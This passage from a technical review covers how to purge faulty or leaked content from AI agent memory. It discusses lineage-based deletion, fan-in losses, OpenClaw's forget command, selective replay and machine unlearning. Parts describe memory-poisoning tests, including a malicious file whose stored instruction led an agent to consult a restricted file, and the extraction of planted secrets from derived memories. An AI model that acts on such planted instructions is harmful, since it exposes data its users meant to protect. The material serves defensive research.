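The first row overstates the problem for a company that only wants to repair its agent, since it includes text in unused parts of the database files, which the agent never reads. The second row is more useful here because it describes a system that has truly destroyed the original message, so everything the attacker still found came from derived memories. With the larger model, the attacker found 67 of 71 secrets in those memories.

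The larger model also copied the exact secret into a derived memory more often, in 60 of 71 cases compared with 14 of 35 for the small one. Chen and colleagues extracted far fewer of their codes from key-fact summaries, under 30%, but they had to question the agent to get them, while Ameur and colleagues read the files.

The attributed rule did well on exact secrets and leaked none in the small model's run. It failed when the model had worked a secret into a longer summary, because the message containing the secret was then not among the three closest items. False rules may often survive the same way.

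### How much a purge removes

The sound rule erased 526 items to forget 35 messages, while the attributed rule erased 56. Forgetting a single message also erased 58 derived memories on average and 234 in the worst case.

The loss depends on fan-in, the number of source entries behind a derived memory. Suppose a company withdraws a random share p of all source entries. A memory with one entry behind it survives with probability 1 − p. A memory with f entries behind it survives only if all f of them do, which has probability (1 − p)^f. The share of derived memories that the company loses is therefore:

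share lost = 1 − (1 − p)^f

If the company withdraws one entry in a hundred (p = 1%) and each derived memory draws on 100 entries (f = 100), the survival probability is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the company loses about 63% of its derived memories. With f = 4, the survival probability is 0.99^4, or about 0.96, and the loss is about 4%.

The measured losses are close to the formula's predictions. When the larger model wrote session summaries, each derived memory drew on an average of 181.5 source messages, and forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories. The formula gives 84% for a memory with 181.5 source messages, but memories from early in a conversation have few sources and are more likely to survive. Ameur and colleagues accounted for this by averaging the formula over the actual distribution of source counts, which gave a prediction of 77.2%. When the same model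 wrote facts from windows of four messages, each fact drew on an average of 3.8 messages, and the predicted and measured losses were both 3.8%.

The formula assumes that the withdrawn entries are scattered at random. A faulty release produces its entries in a block, so fewer summaries are affected if the agent writes each one from a small window of messages. Forty scattered messages would affect about forty windows of four messages each, while forty consecutive ones would affect ten or eleven. If each summary draws on earlier summaries, the age of the fault matters more, because everything written since may derive from it and have to be withdrawn. A team that finds the error after two days would lose at most two days of derived memories, but one that finds it after a year could lose most of that year's.

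Losing derived memories does less harm if the agent can still search its source entries. Using the small model, Ameur and colleagues took questions whose evidence had survived and measured how often one of the top ten search results came from the right session. When the agent could search only derived memories, forgetting 1% of messages cut this rate from 63.2% to 18.9%. When it could also search the raw messages, the rate fell only from 79.5% to 70.2%. In the refund example, the shop would lose the note about Lee's e-mail preference but could still find s2, unless it had deleted its source entries after summarising them.

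### Why small writing windows are the main remedy

Removing the chains of summaries would only partly limit the loss. Ameur and colleagues calculated from their logs that the loss from forgetting 1% of messages would fall from 74.8% to 59.7% if the model read the original messages of earlier sessions instead of the summaries. The loss would remain high because each memory would still depend on about a hundred messages. If the model read no earlier sessions at all, the loss would fall to 18.9%.

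The other way to lower fan-in is to write from fewer messages at a time. Ameur and colleagues ran the small model on two conversations with windows of different sizes. The answer score, taken before any forgetting, measures word overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Messages in the window | Average fan-in | Loss when forgetting 1% | Loss when forgetting 10% | Answer score |
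|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0% | 18.6% | 23.5 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.9% | 33.0% | 24.1 |
| 8 | 7.0 | 7.0% | 51.7% | 20.7 |
| 16 | 11.7 | 12.0% | 66.8% | 18.2 |
| Whole session plus earlier memories | 126.2 | 64.4% | 100% | 12.9 |

Smaller windows didn't make the answers worse, and windows of four gave the best score. The larger model showed the same advantage on all ten conversations, scoring 31.8 with windows of four and 27.8 with whole sessions. After the system forgot 1% of the messages, these scores fell to 30.7 and 13.8. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving entries restored both scores to their original level.

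The two conversations took 214 short model calls with small windows, instead of 38 long ones. Small windows also make lineage more important, because a model that reads only a few messages copies more of their details. In the scheme with an independent key per item, the small model's derived memories exposed all 11 planted secrets with windows of two, compared with seven when it read whole sessions.

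Smaller windows also have a limit that these scores don't measure. A model that reads four messages at a time can't detect patterns across several weeks, and finding these is the whole purpose of a reflection. A company could write facts from small windows and accept that it may lose its reflections in a purge, but it can't reduce a reflection's fan-in without removing some of the reflection's evidence. And smaller windows don't help with memories that the agent has already written from long prompts.

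By default, Mem0 shows the model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts, so every memory soon has many sources. When Ameur and colleagues ran Mem0 with Linera on 60 messages and asked it to forget those with secrets, only three of 130 memories survived.

### Recording less than the whole prompt

Losses on this scale are the main objection to the sound rule. *GIF* (2026) argues that conservative labels spread to nearly everything the agent later reads and end up blocking useful information, and it proposes measuring influence instead. The method slightly changes the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and checks how much the probabilities of the possible outputs change. If they barely change, little information has flowed from the passage to the output. A company could use this measure to keep memories that s1 hardly influenced, but it would have to choose a threshold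 and would need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes another approach, from earlier work by Siddiqui and colleagues. The software first works out which messages influenced a response, then has the model write the response again with only those messages in the prompt. The record of parents is then short but still lists everything the model saw when it wrote the final text. That text depends on the full prompt only through the choice of messages. Using this approach for memory writing would add work for every summary, though most summaries will never be purged.

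Lineage can also be reconstructed afterwards. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that audits records of an agent's run for copied content and for cases where a source influenced a decision without leaving any text behind. On 400 test scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, it found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. That is good enough to help with older memories, but it misses about one flow in 15. If the missed flow is the one from s1 to r, a purge that relies on the tool will miss w and n as well as r.

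### Deletion by lineage in OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people use through messaging apps, added deletion by lineage in August 2026. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes describe a "memory forget" command that removes memories that came from chosen conversations, or "sessions". OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026) gives departing employees and requests under privacy law as the main reasons for the feature.

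In OpenClaw, a scheduled background process called "dreaming" collects notes from many sessions, and a model merges them into a file of long-term memories. Previously, OpenClaw had no reliable way to trace a merged memory back to its sessions. Ordinary code now records the sessions behind each entry in a separate database table, which the model can't edit. When two entries merge, the new entry is linked to the sessions of both.

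A user can select sessions by identifier, participant or outside source, such as Gmail, and preview the result. OpenClaw then removes every tracked entry derived from a selected session, even if other sessions also contributed. It doesn't use a model to subtract one session's share from merged text. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, the cleanup also covers matching lines in the notes, search index entries, stored embeddings, and the copies saved before each merge.

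The original transcripts stay in place, so the next dreaming run could recreate the same memories from them. To prevent this, OpenClaw records each selected session as forgotten before it removes anything. Automatic intake, later imports of old sessions and transcript indexing all check this record, even when the user forces a full reindex. Indexing checks again just before it publishes its results, in case it started before the purge.

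The documentation is frank about what the command doesn't cover:

- The original transcripts and their archives remain, as do exports, external backups, other plugins' stores and other agents' memories.
- Entries from before lineage tracking have no recorded sessions, so the command can't select them that way.
- If the agent edited a memory file directly, OpenClaw reports the file for review but usually leaves the text alone, unless a line matches a tracked entry or an exact quotation.
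- Paraphrases without recorded lineage can remain. An empty preview only means that the command found nothing more to remove.

OpenClaw also warns that a forgotten-session record doesn't physically erase the data, and that a later conversation can bring the same information back.

OpenClaw's records cover less than Linera's sound rule. According to the plan, the model lists which earlier entries it merged into each result, and the code combines those entries' sessions. But the prompt contains all the candidates and the current memory file, so one entry could influence another's wording without being merged into it, and the table would not show the connection. The table also doesn't record which memories the agent recalled during a session. If the agent learned the 90-day rule on Monday and repeated it in its own words on Thursday, a memory drawn from Thursday's conversation would list only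 Thursday as its source.

OpenClaw is stricter with web content. Its *Memory architecture* explains that once a tool returns text it declares as coming from the network, the software treats everything the agent writes in the rest of that turn as untrusted, regardless of content. This rule stops applying at the user's next message, although the web text may still be in the conversation.

The command cannot select sessions by software version, but after a faulty release a company could list every session that ran on the bad version and forget them all. It would also have to look for later sessions in which the agent used what it had learned from them. Because the command works on whole sessions, it would remove their sound memories along with the faulty ones.

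## The case for rebuilding memory from clean sources

When the shop withdraws s1 and everything derived from it, its agent loses the summary r, the reflection w and the note n. An agent that had never stored s1 would still have some version of all three. It would have summarised Monday's other entries, Lee's e-mail preference and the refund on day 25, and used that summary for the weekly reflection. Withdrawal therefore removes the error but also removes sound information that the agent would have had without the fault.

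Supporters of rebuilding want a stricter result. After the purge, the agent should be in the state it would have reached if it had never encountered the fault. This requires removing the faulty content and adding the memories the agent would have written without the fault.

### The never-exposed standard

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) gives this idea an exact definition for companies that hold personal data. It compares a real world, where a user sends data to a company and later asks the company to delete it, with an ideal world, where the user never sends anything. The deletion succeeds if the company's memory and its communication with everyone else have the same, or very nearly the same, probability distribution in both worlds.

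The definition also covers derived data, and Garg and colleagues note that this is stricter than the EU's data protection law, which they read as requiring only deletion of the data itself. To meet the definition, a company must also keep records from the start, because it can't remove the effects of an entry without knowing where it used the entry.

Restoring an old snapshot meets only half of the standard. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a memory service with version control, in which every read after a rollback behaves as if only the restored version existed. If the shop rolled back to Sunday night, it would remove s1, r, w and n, but it would also lose everything else stored since then, including s2 and s3, which arrived on the same day as s1. To meet the whole standard, the shop has to reprocess the sound entries that came after the snapshot.

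*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) set up each test agent twice, with one copy serving as a never-exposed control. The exposed copy received a made-up secret, stored a summary that contained it, and then had the original message deleted. The control received a neutral message and went through the same steps. A single direct question recovered the secret from 68% of the 200 exposed agents and from none of the controls. When the researchers also removed every summary that drew on the deleted message and rebuilt it from the remaining messages, they recovered no secrets.

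That result comes from easy conditions. The lineage was complete, and the summaries were just the original messages joined together, so a fixed rule could rebuild them perfectly. A summary written by a language model leaves more room for error.

### A session as a chain of states

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, worked out how much computation the standard requires in a running session. They treat the session as a series of steps. At step t the agent receives an input o(t), such as a user message, a stored memory or a tool result, and moves to a new state:

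R(t) = F(R(t − 1), o(t))

F stands for one step of the model and the program around it. The state R(t) includes the agent's working memory, summaries, unfinished plans and key-value cache (KV cache). The KV cache holds numbers the model has already computed for the text in its prompt, so the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. The session has T steps, and the fault first enters at step τ.

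Let R*(t) be the agent's state at time t in a hypothetical session with the same inputs, except that o(τ) doesn't contain the fault. An exact repair has to turn the agent's current state, R(T), into R*(T), the state it would have reached without the fault.

The two sessions are identical up to step τ − 1 because they start in the same state and receive the same inputs. The company has therefore already computed this part of the never-exposed session and can reuse it.

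The sessions may differ from step τ on. Each step reads the whole previous state, so by the reasoning behind the sound rule, every later state is suspect. The company has to discard these states and recompute them in order.

Yao and colleagues do this with an algorithm they call selective replay:

1. Look up the fault in the lineage records and find τ, the step at which it entered.
2. Restore the last saved state before τ. For the KV cache, this only means cutting off the end, since the clean part is the beginning of the contaminated cache.
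3. Take the recorded inputs from that point on, remove the fault and keep everything else word for word.
4. Reuse the recorded results of tools that only read data, or run those tools again on a snapshot. Simulate tools that change something, such as a payment, so that the change doesn't happen twice.
5. Run F on each input in turn, so that the model writes new answers, summaries and plans.

Replay works because it starts from R(τ − 1), which equals R*(τ − 1). At step τ it receives the same input as the never-exposed session, so it reaches R*(τ). The same argument applies to every later step, so the replay ends at R*(T).

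In the worst case, no exact method can do it in fewer steps if it can only read stored records and run F. Any stored state from step τ onwards may be wrong, so the last usable one is R(τ − 1). Each run of F moves one step forward, and getting from step τ − 1 to step T takes T − (τ − 1) runs:

minimum number of steps = T − τ + 1

Suppose a session has 100 steps and the fault enters at step 80. Steps 1 to 79 are clean, so the company has to redo only the 21 steps from 80 to 100, rather than all 100. Step 80 is redone because its input may also have contained sound material that the agent still has to process. If the fault had entered at step 5, the repair would take 96 steps and save only four.

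The proof still works if the company replaces the fault instead of removing it. The shop could put the 30-day rule in place of s1 and replay from there. If the bad release instead distorted its summaries of accurate messages, F itself was wrong. The company would then set τ to the first step the bad release ran and replay from there with the restored version.

### What the proof takes for granted

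The proof needs fixed randomness because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs on the same input can differ even without a fault. When Yao and colleagues used the same random seeds for selective replay and a full restart, the outputs were identical in all 450 samples. A company may not be able to arrange this on a busy server. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault-free run that differed from its reference at the 30th token (a token is a word or piece of a word), only because the server had processed several requests together in low-precision arithmetic. Yao and colleagues allow for randomness with a weaker definition, which requires only that the repaired agent behave with nearly the same probabilities as the never-exposed one.

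The second assumption is harder to meet in customer support. Apart from the fault, all later inputs must match what the never-exposed agent would have received. Recorded documents and repeatable tool results usually satisfy this, but people react to what the agent tells them. A customer who writes "you told me I had 90 days" would have written something else, or nothing, if the agent had given the right limit. The shop can delete that message before the replay, but it can't find out what the customer would have sent instead. Garg and colleagues ran into the same difficulty and excluded it from their definition by requiring that the user whose data the company deletes pass nothing on to other users.

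The third assumption is that the agent did nothing irreversible after step τ. If it paid a refund on day 60 because of s1, replay can't recover the money. In this case, the repaired memory also shouldn't match that of an agent that was never exposed, because the shop needs a record of the payment.

Computer security researchers faced this problem before language model agents existed. In *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010) described RETRO, a system that repaired Linux computers after break-ins. It undid the attacker's changes, reran the affected legitimate actions, and used compensating actions for effects outside the computer. For the shop, a compensating action might be an e-mail that corrects a promise. RETRO's record-keeping slowed programs by 35% to 127% and took up 4 to 150 gigabytes a day.

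### How much computation replay saves

Yao and colleagues ran selective replay on 280 sessions adapted from three public test collections, mostly with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Each session continued for 12 turns after the unwanted information entered. Selective replay recomputed 133 tokens on average, about a ninth of the 1,235 recomputed by a full restart. Neither method leaked the information afterwards, and their results matched in the study's probes and behavioural tests.

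Most of this saving doesn't require lineage. A restart that reused the cached clean beginning needed only 202 tokens, and model servers already commonly reuse cached text this way. The rest of the saving, from 202 to 133 tokens, came from later turns unrelated to the unwanted information. These made up half of all later turns in this test. Selective replay fed their recorded text back to the model, which is faster than having the model write it again.

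Selective replay requires the software to know which turns are unrelated to the unwanted information. The software had this knowledge from the start in the experiment, but the proof assumes no such knowledge. When every later turn depended on the unwanted information, selective replay took exactly as much work as the cached restart. A company without reliable information about individual turns should therefore expect the work required to be closer to that of the cached restart.

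As the formula predicts, replay took fewer tokens when the fault came later. On sessions from LongMemEval, a test of long-term chat memory, moving the unwanted information from the first turn to the last reduced the replay from 1,218 tokens to 162. A full restart took 1,330 tokens wherever the information appeared.

### Cutting out only the faulty words

Removing only the faulty passage from the state would take even less computation. Yao and colleagues tried this on 30 sessions from each collection by cutting the passage's entries out of the KV cache. The table gives the share of sessions in which the information still appeared in an answer, a tool call or a memory. The last column shows how much the agent's tool use differed from a restarted agent's, with 0 meaning no difference. AgentDojo contains office, banking and travel tasks, and ToolSandbox tests conversations in which the agent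 uses tools.

| What the researchers removed | Leaks, AgentDojo | Leaks, LongMemEval | Leaks, ToolSandbox | Distance from a restarted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 83% | 100% | 0.38 |
| Only the passage | 13% | 63% | 93% | 0.47 |
| The passage and everything derived from it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.23 |
| The same, followed by replay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Cutting out the passage failed because the model had computed the cache entries for the surrounding text with the passage in its context, so those entries still carried some of its content. Cutting it out also damaged the cache, which made the agent act worse than if the passage had been left in. Withdrawing everything derived from the passage stopped the leaks, but the agent still acted differently from one that had never seen the passage, because it lacked summaries and plans that the other agent would have had. This is the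 best direct evidence that withdrawal falls short of the never-exposed standard.

Deleting the known words from stored text isn't safe either, even though it has no cache entries to damage. In their main experiment, Yao and colleagues removed the exact wording everywhere in the transcript and rebuilt the session from what was left. The wording never came back, yet the agent's actions differed from the restarted agent's about as much as they did without any deletion (0.39 against 0.37). Saleh and colleagues stored the parts of a secret in separate entries, together with a public rule for combining them. The complete secret no longer appeared anywhere in memory, but three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

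The cache also matters for conversations still open during the purge. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) notes that an agent's records can return correctly to an earlier state while the model still reads the old cache. If a customer is chatting with the shop's agent during the purge, the shop should end or replay that session, because its prompt may still contain s1.

### Replaying only the affected memory writes

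The minimum of T − τ + 1 steps applies when each step reads everything before it. In long-term memory, a write often depends on only some of the earlier ones. The agent wrote q without seeing s1, and it may write hundreds of other notes after Monday that have nothing to do with refunds. With good lineage records, a company can keep all of these notes unchanged and replay only the writes inside the closure.

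Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay* (2026), tested rebuilding memory from clean sources on agents that had read a malicious file and stored its instructions. The repair software withdraws everything derived from the file, then repeats only the steps that wrote the affected memories, using cleaned inputs. If it can't clean a step's inputs, for instance because the bad content also influenced what the agent decided to do, it restores an earlier checkpoint and replays everything after that.

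The main test used eight chains of tasks with four sessions each. When the agent stored its memories as separate entries, withdrawal alone stopped the attack, but the agent then got no later questions right about the sound facts it had remembered. Restoring a checkpoint and selective replay also stopped the attack, and with either method the agent got 75% of those questions right. After the attack was discovered, restoring a checkpoint took 17 model calls and selective replay took 9. Runs without any repair took 8, so selective replay seems to have added about one call and restoring a checkpoint about nine.

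Selective replay had no advantage for agents that kept one rolling summary, because such a summary carries a fault into every later version. The software fell back to the checkpoint every time and needed the full 17 calls.

A fixed program stood in for the language model in these runs. Uyar then repeated two of the task chains three times each with a real model of 14 billion parameters. In the travel case, the malicious file contained an instruction to consult a restricted file for reimbursement questions. The agent stored that instruction along with a correct fact about a contractor's reimbursement tier. The repair withdrew four items and repeated two memory writes. The agent then went back to the public travel policy and still remembered the contractor's tier. All six repaired runs succeeded, while the attack continued to work in all six unrepaired runs. The test was small and used memory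 with separate entries, where the method should do best, and Uyar told the software which file was malicious.

Repeating fewer steps can also leave more of the problem unfixed. In repair experiments by Wang and colleagues, a narrow replay took 5.7 model calls per case and a broad one took 24, but the failure came back in 26.6% of the cases the narrow replay had fixed, compared with 7.1% for the broad one.

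### Rewriting summaries from the surviving messages

Ameur and colleagues tested rebuilding on a much larger memory. After forgetting a random share of the messages, they had the same model rewrite the lost derived memories from what survived, using one call for each session or window that had lost any. The new memories had only surviving items in their lineage, so the sound rule's guarantee still held.

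The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on ten long conversations with 272 sessions. The answer score is the same word-overlap measure as before and covers only questions whose evidence survived.

| Memories written from | Messages forgotten | Score before | Score after the purge | Score after rewriting | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 1% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 | 169 |
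| Whole sessions | 10% | 27.8 | 2.0 | 27.3 | 272 |
| Windows of four messages | 1% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 57 |
| Windows of four messages | 10% | 31.8 | 26.6 | 31.9 | 498 |

Rewriting restored the scores in all four cases. Rewriting whole sessions, though, was close to starting again. Forgetting 1% of the messages meant rewriting 169 of the 272 sessions, and forgetting 10% meant rewriting all of them. With small windows, about 60 lost messages required only 57 short calls. Even rewriting whole sessions was a modest amount of work for a company whose business is running agents. The 169 sessions took 19 minutes on one graphics processor, and all 272 took 27 minutes.

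Results for other models were less consistent. Llama-3.2-3B, tested on two conversations, fell from 28.5 to 16.1 after a 1% purge and recovered only to 26.9 after rewriting. The smallest model rose above its original score, from 12.9 to 17.2. Ameur and colleagues suggest that its new memories were slightly easier to find because the model wrote them from fewer messages, but they don't put much weight on the difference.

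These scores show that the rebuilt memory is about as useful as the old one, but not that it matches what an agent that never saw the faulty content would have written. A rewritten summary can also contain a new mistake even when the average score is good.

### Rebuilding the refund memories

For the shop, the rebuild is small. It withdraws s1, r, w and n, keeps s0, s2, s3 and q, and has the restored version of the agent write three new texts:

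| Old memory | New memory | Parents | Source entries behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | r′, Monday's summary | s2, s3 | s2, s3 |
| w | w′, weekly reflection | r′, q | s0, s2, s3 |
| n | n′, "contact Lee by e-mail" | r′; cites s2 | s2, s3 |

The shop has to write r′ first because w′ and n′ both depend on it. If the shop wrote w′ first, the agent would have to work without Monday's summary or use the old one, which would bring back the 90-day limit. The new summary r′ might read "Lee prefers e-mail. The shop paid a refund on day 25." Once the texts are ready, the shop computes their embeddings and replaces the old ones in the vector index.

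None of this gives the agent the correct limit. A shop that wants the 30-day rule in the summary can replace s1 with the correction c before starting the rebuild, and r′ then has three parents.

For an exact rebuild, the shop also has to repeat the memory searches, because the search that returned r and q when the agent wrote w might have returned something else without s1 in memory. The repeated search should cover only memories that existed at the end of that week. Otherwise, w′ could draw on a conversation from the following month and would not be the reflection that a fault-free agent would have written at the time.

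Rebuilding depends on what the shop has kept. If it deletes source entries once the agent has summarised them, s2 and s3 are gone and their content survives only in r, mixed with the 90-day rule. Content sent straight to AgentCore's extraction step has the same problem, because it leaves no source entry. A company that plans to rebuild its agents' memory therefore has to keep the raw messages for as long as it might take to discover a fault, even though privacy rules may give it reason to delete them sooner.

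## The case for treating the purge as machine unlearning

A company can only rebuild memories that it can read and rewrite. It can't do this with a model's weights, which mix together the traces of many training examples. *Machine unlearning*, a field that dates back to 2015, studies how to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Some researchers now count an agent's memory as part of the same task. If they are right, a company can use a definition of success and methods from that field.

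### From subtraction to partial retraining

The term "machine unlearning" comes from *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015). Computers derive new data from raw data and then derive more data from that, and Cao and Yang wanted systems to forget the whole chain. For example, after a friend borrowed a lab member's laptop and searched for the television show "Jeopardy!", Google kept sending news about the show to the lab member's phone, even after he had deleted the search. Besides protecting privacy, Cao and Yang wanted systems to recover from wrong entries and from bad training data planted by attackers, which is close to the shop's situation.

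Retraining without the bad data works, but it took more than a day for one of their test systems, a detector of malicious JavaScript. Cao and Yang therefore rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depends on its training examples only through a few sums:

G = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ)

The software forgets an example by subtracting that example's term from each sum and recomputing the model. Suppose a shop has paid refunds of 20, 30, 40 and 90 euros and stores the total, 180, and the count, 4. The average is 45 euros. If the 90-euro refund was recorded by mistake, the shop subtracts 90 from the total and 1 from the count and gets 90 / 3 = 30 euros, the average it would have had without the mistake. With this method, the JavaScript detector could forget an example in less than a second.

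Subtraction doesn't work for deep neural networks. They learn in many small steps, and an example's effect on the weights depends on all the steps before it, so there is no fixed term to subtract. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) returns to retraining but reduces how much is needed. Its method, SISA, divides the training data into S shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. To forget an example, only the model trained on its shard has to be retrained.

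SISA also divides each shard into R slices and adds them one at a time, saving a copy of the weights before each new slice. Retraining can start from the last copy made before the unwanted example arrived. Step i trains on slices 1 to i and costs i units of work, so all the steps together cost 1 + 2 + … + R = R(R + 1)/2 units. If the example is in the last slice, only the last step has to run again, at a cost of R units. The best possible speed-up for one deletion is therefore:

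speed-up = S × (R + 1)/2

With 20 shards and 50 slices, this comes to 510. The gain shrinks quickly when several deletions fall in different shards. In tests with that setup, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from purchase records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by about 19 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points.

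### Exact and approximate unlearning

SISA is a form of *exact unlearning*. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, F the part to forget, and U the unlearning method. As Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define it, unlearning is exact if

U(A(D), F) has the same probability distribution as A(D without F).

The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. *Approximate unlearning* relaxes this requirement. It is the usual choice for large language models because retraining one for every deletion costs too much (*Unlearning What Matters*, 2026).

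Most approximate methods start from the trained model and adjust its weights. A simple one, gradient difference, trains the model to minimise

loss = −(error on the data to forget) + (error on the data to keep).

This makes the model worse at the unwanted examples and is meant to preserve everything else. But a low loss doesn't show that the weights resemble those of a retrained model. The model may only have stopped giving the answer, which Xu and colleagues treat as a separate outcome called behavioural suppression.

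In 2026, most of these methods still seem to suppress information rather than remove it. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted personal details in the weights of three models with seven to nine billion parameters and applied twenty published unlearning methods. They then ran each model as an agent and searched its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and summaries as well as its answers. No method demonstrably removed the details. By their criteria, the only method that made an agent forget selectively corrupts the prompt before the model processes it and leaves the weights unchanged.

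The knowledge also comes back easily. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained models again on the forgotten data, and those treated with three common methods quickly recovered it. The paper's own method delayed the recovery but did not match retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes this to existing methods mainly changing the dominant directions in a model's internal representations, changes that further training easily reverses. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that the hidden representations keep the knowledge while the model stops expressing it.

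*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes models that no longer recall a fact directly but can still infer it from other facts they know. It proposes mapping those supporting facts and unlearning enough of them to block every such inference. Agent memory has the same weakness, since an agent can infer a purged 90-day refund rule from a refund paid on day 60. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey from January, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that current solutions are immature.

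### The analogy, term by term

The refund example fits the vocabulary of machine unlearning well:

| Machine unlearning | Agent memory | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Source entries | s0, s1, s2, s3 |
| Data to forget | Faulty source entries | s1 |
| Training | Writing derived memories | The agent writes q, r, w and n |
| Weights | Derived memories | q, r, w, n |
| Retraining without the data | Rebuild from sound sources | The agent writes r′, w′ and n′ |
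| Retrained model | Agent that never saw the fault | An agent with s0, s2, s3, q, r′, w′ and n′ |

The last row is the never-exposed standard that supporters of rebuilding also use. The analogy also applies to evidence. A language model can summarise the same messages in many ways, so the shop can't prove that r′ is clean by comparing it with another summary. Bourtoule and colleagues had the same difficulty with weights, and they base their proof of removal on the procedure that produced the new model. The shop's equivalent proof is a log showing that s1 and its descendants were absent from the prompt when the agent wrote r′.

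The design of SISA also carries over to agent memory. Small writing windows, which Ameur and colleagues recommend, serve as shards because each source entry can influence only a few memories. Saved copies of the memory serve as slices. Small windows make it harder for an agent to write good reflections, just as a model trained on one shard may be weak because it has seen too little data.

Bourtoule and colleagues also reduced the expected amount of retraining by grouping data that users were likely to ask them to delete. A company could apply this to new releases by storing everything a release writes separately from older memories until the company trusts that release. If the release is faulty, most of the damage will be in one place.

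The exact definition may be stricter than a fault purge needs, though. Bourtoule and colleagues deliberately left out the repair of models damaged by planted data, because such a repair only has to restore the lost accuracy. The shop can similarly tolerate a harmless trace of s1 in the wording of a summary.

### Where the analogy fails

Nobody can identify which weights came from one training example, so approximate methods have to change weights that also hold other knowledge. Memories are separate texts, and software can record what each was derived from, so the shop can rewrite r, w and n and leave q alone. Exact removal of a fault is therefore often practical, and an approximate method would sacrifice exactness to save very little work.

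Changing the model's weights also wouldn't fix the shop's fault. Xu and colleagues point out that information in an agent's memory may never have been part of the model's training. The shop's model never learned the 90-day rule. It reads the rule in its prompt each time, so the weights contain nothing to unlearn. If the shop rents its model from another company, it can't use these methods anyway. Yu and colleagues found that every method in their collection needs access to the weights, the model's input layer or the process that generates its text, and commercial services offer none of these.

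Tests designed for weights also miss data held outside them. When Yu and colleagues put personal details in the prompt or in a searchable store, two standard unlearning tests, TOFU and MUSE, detected no leak because they query only the model itself. An agent running on Llama-3.1-8B revealed the details in 22% to 86% of queries, depending on where the details had been placed.

In another way, memory is harder to clean than the models Cao and Yang worked with. They built their models from sums, so they could subtract an example. A summary doesn't allow this, because the agent wrote r from s1, s2 and s3 together, and the influence of s1 may extend beyond the words "90 days". The text encoder likewise computes the embedding from the whole of r, and subtracting the embedding of s1 from it will not in general give the embedding of r′.

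Subtraction does work for numbers that ordinary code calculates. If the weekly report takes its refund total from a database, the shop can remove a wrong refund and recalculate. A company could make later purges easier by having the database calculate totals and averages and using the model only to write the text around them.

### When an agent trains on its memories

The analogy is strongest for agents that turn their memories into weights. Such an agent may train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged model, on records of its past work. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao et al., 2026) describes an intermediate design, MemT-1.0, which leaves its trained weights alone but stores memories by repeatedly updating a matrix of numbers. A company can't read the matrix to find a stored sentence, such as the one about refunds, so to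 correct a fact there it would need evidence of which updates led the model to recall it.

Suppose the shop trains an adapter every night on the agent's summaries. On Monday night, the adapter learns the 90-day rule from r. The shop later discovers the error, withdraws s1, r, w and n, and rebuilds them correctly. The next morning, the adapter leads the agent to promise a customer 90 days, and the agent saves that promise as a new memory. The memory store now contains the error again, in an entry with no recorded connection to s1.

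*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *backflow*. It also happens in the other direction, when a model that has unlearned a fact reads it again in a memory and the company then trains on the agent's output.

Lineage can cover this case if the shop treats the adapter as one more derived memory. The adapter's parents are all the texts in its training set, and it is a parent of everything the agent writes while using it. By the sound rule, the closure of s1 then includes the adapter and all text written with it since Monday night. That is a heavy loss, but the shop can still make an exact repair by discarding the adapter, returning to the original model, which never learned the faulty rule, and training a new adapter on the clean memories. Approximate unlearning becomes attractive when the shop can't afford this repair or no longer has the training texts.

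### Synchronized Backflow Unlearning

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), cleans the memory and the weights together, starting with the memory so that the model doesn't pick up the unwanted content again while its weights change.

SBU first puts the unwanted memory entries on a blocklist that every search must check. It then follows the lineage to summaries, reflections and stored facts, and finally deletes the original entries with their embeddings. The formal definition removes every derived memory that can be reached from an unwanted entry. The accompanying procedure instead marks reflections as outdated, lowers a reference count for items that also rest on other entries, and deletes only those whose count reaches zero. In the refund example, the definition would remove r, while the procedure could keep it because s2 and s3 still support it. However, the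 reference count does not track r's content, so r would still state the 90-day limit until someone rewrote it.

For the weights, SBU uses a second model with random, untrained weights as a reference. On the data to forget, it pushes the trained model's predictions towards those of the random one, and on the data to keep it continues ordinary training:

loss = error on the data to keep + λT² × (distance from the random model on the data to forget)

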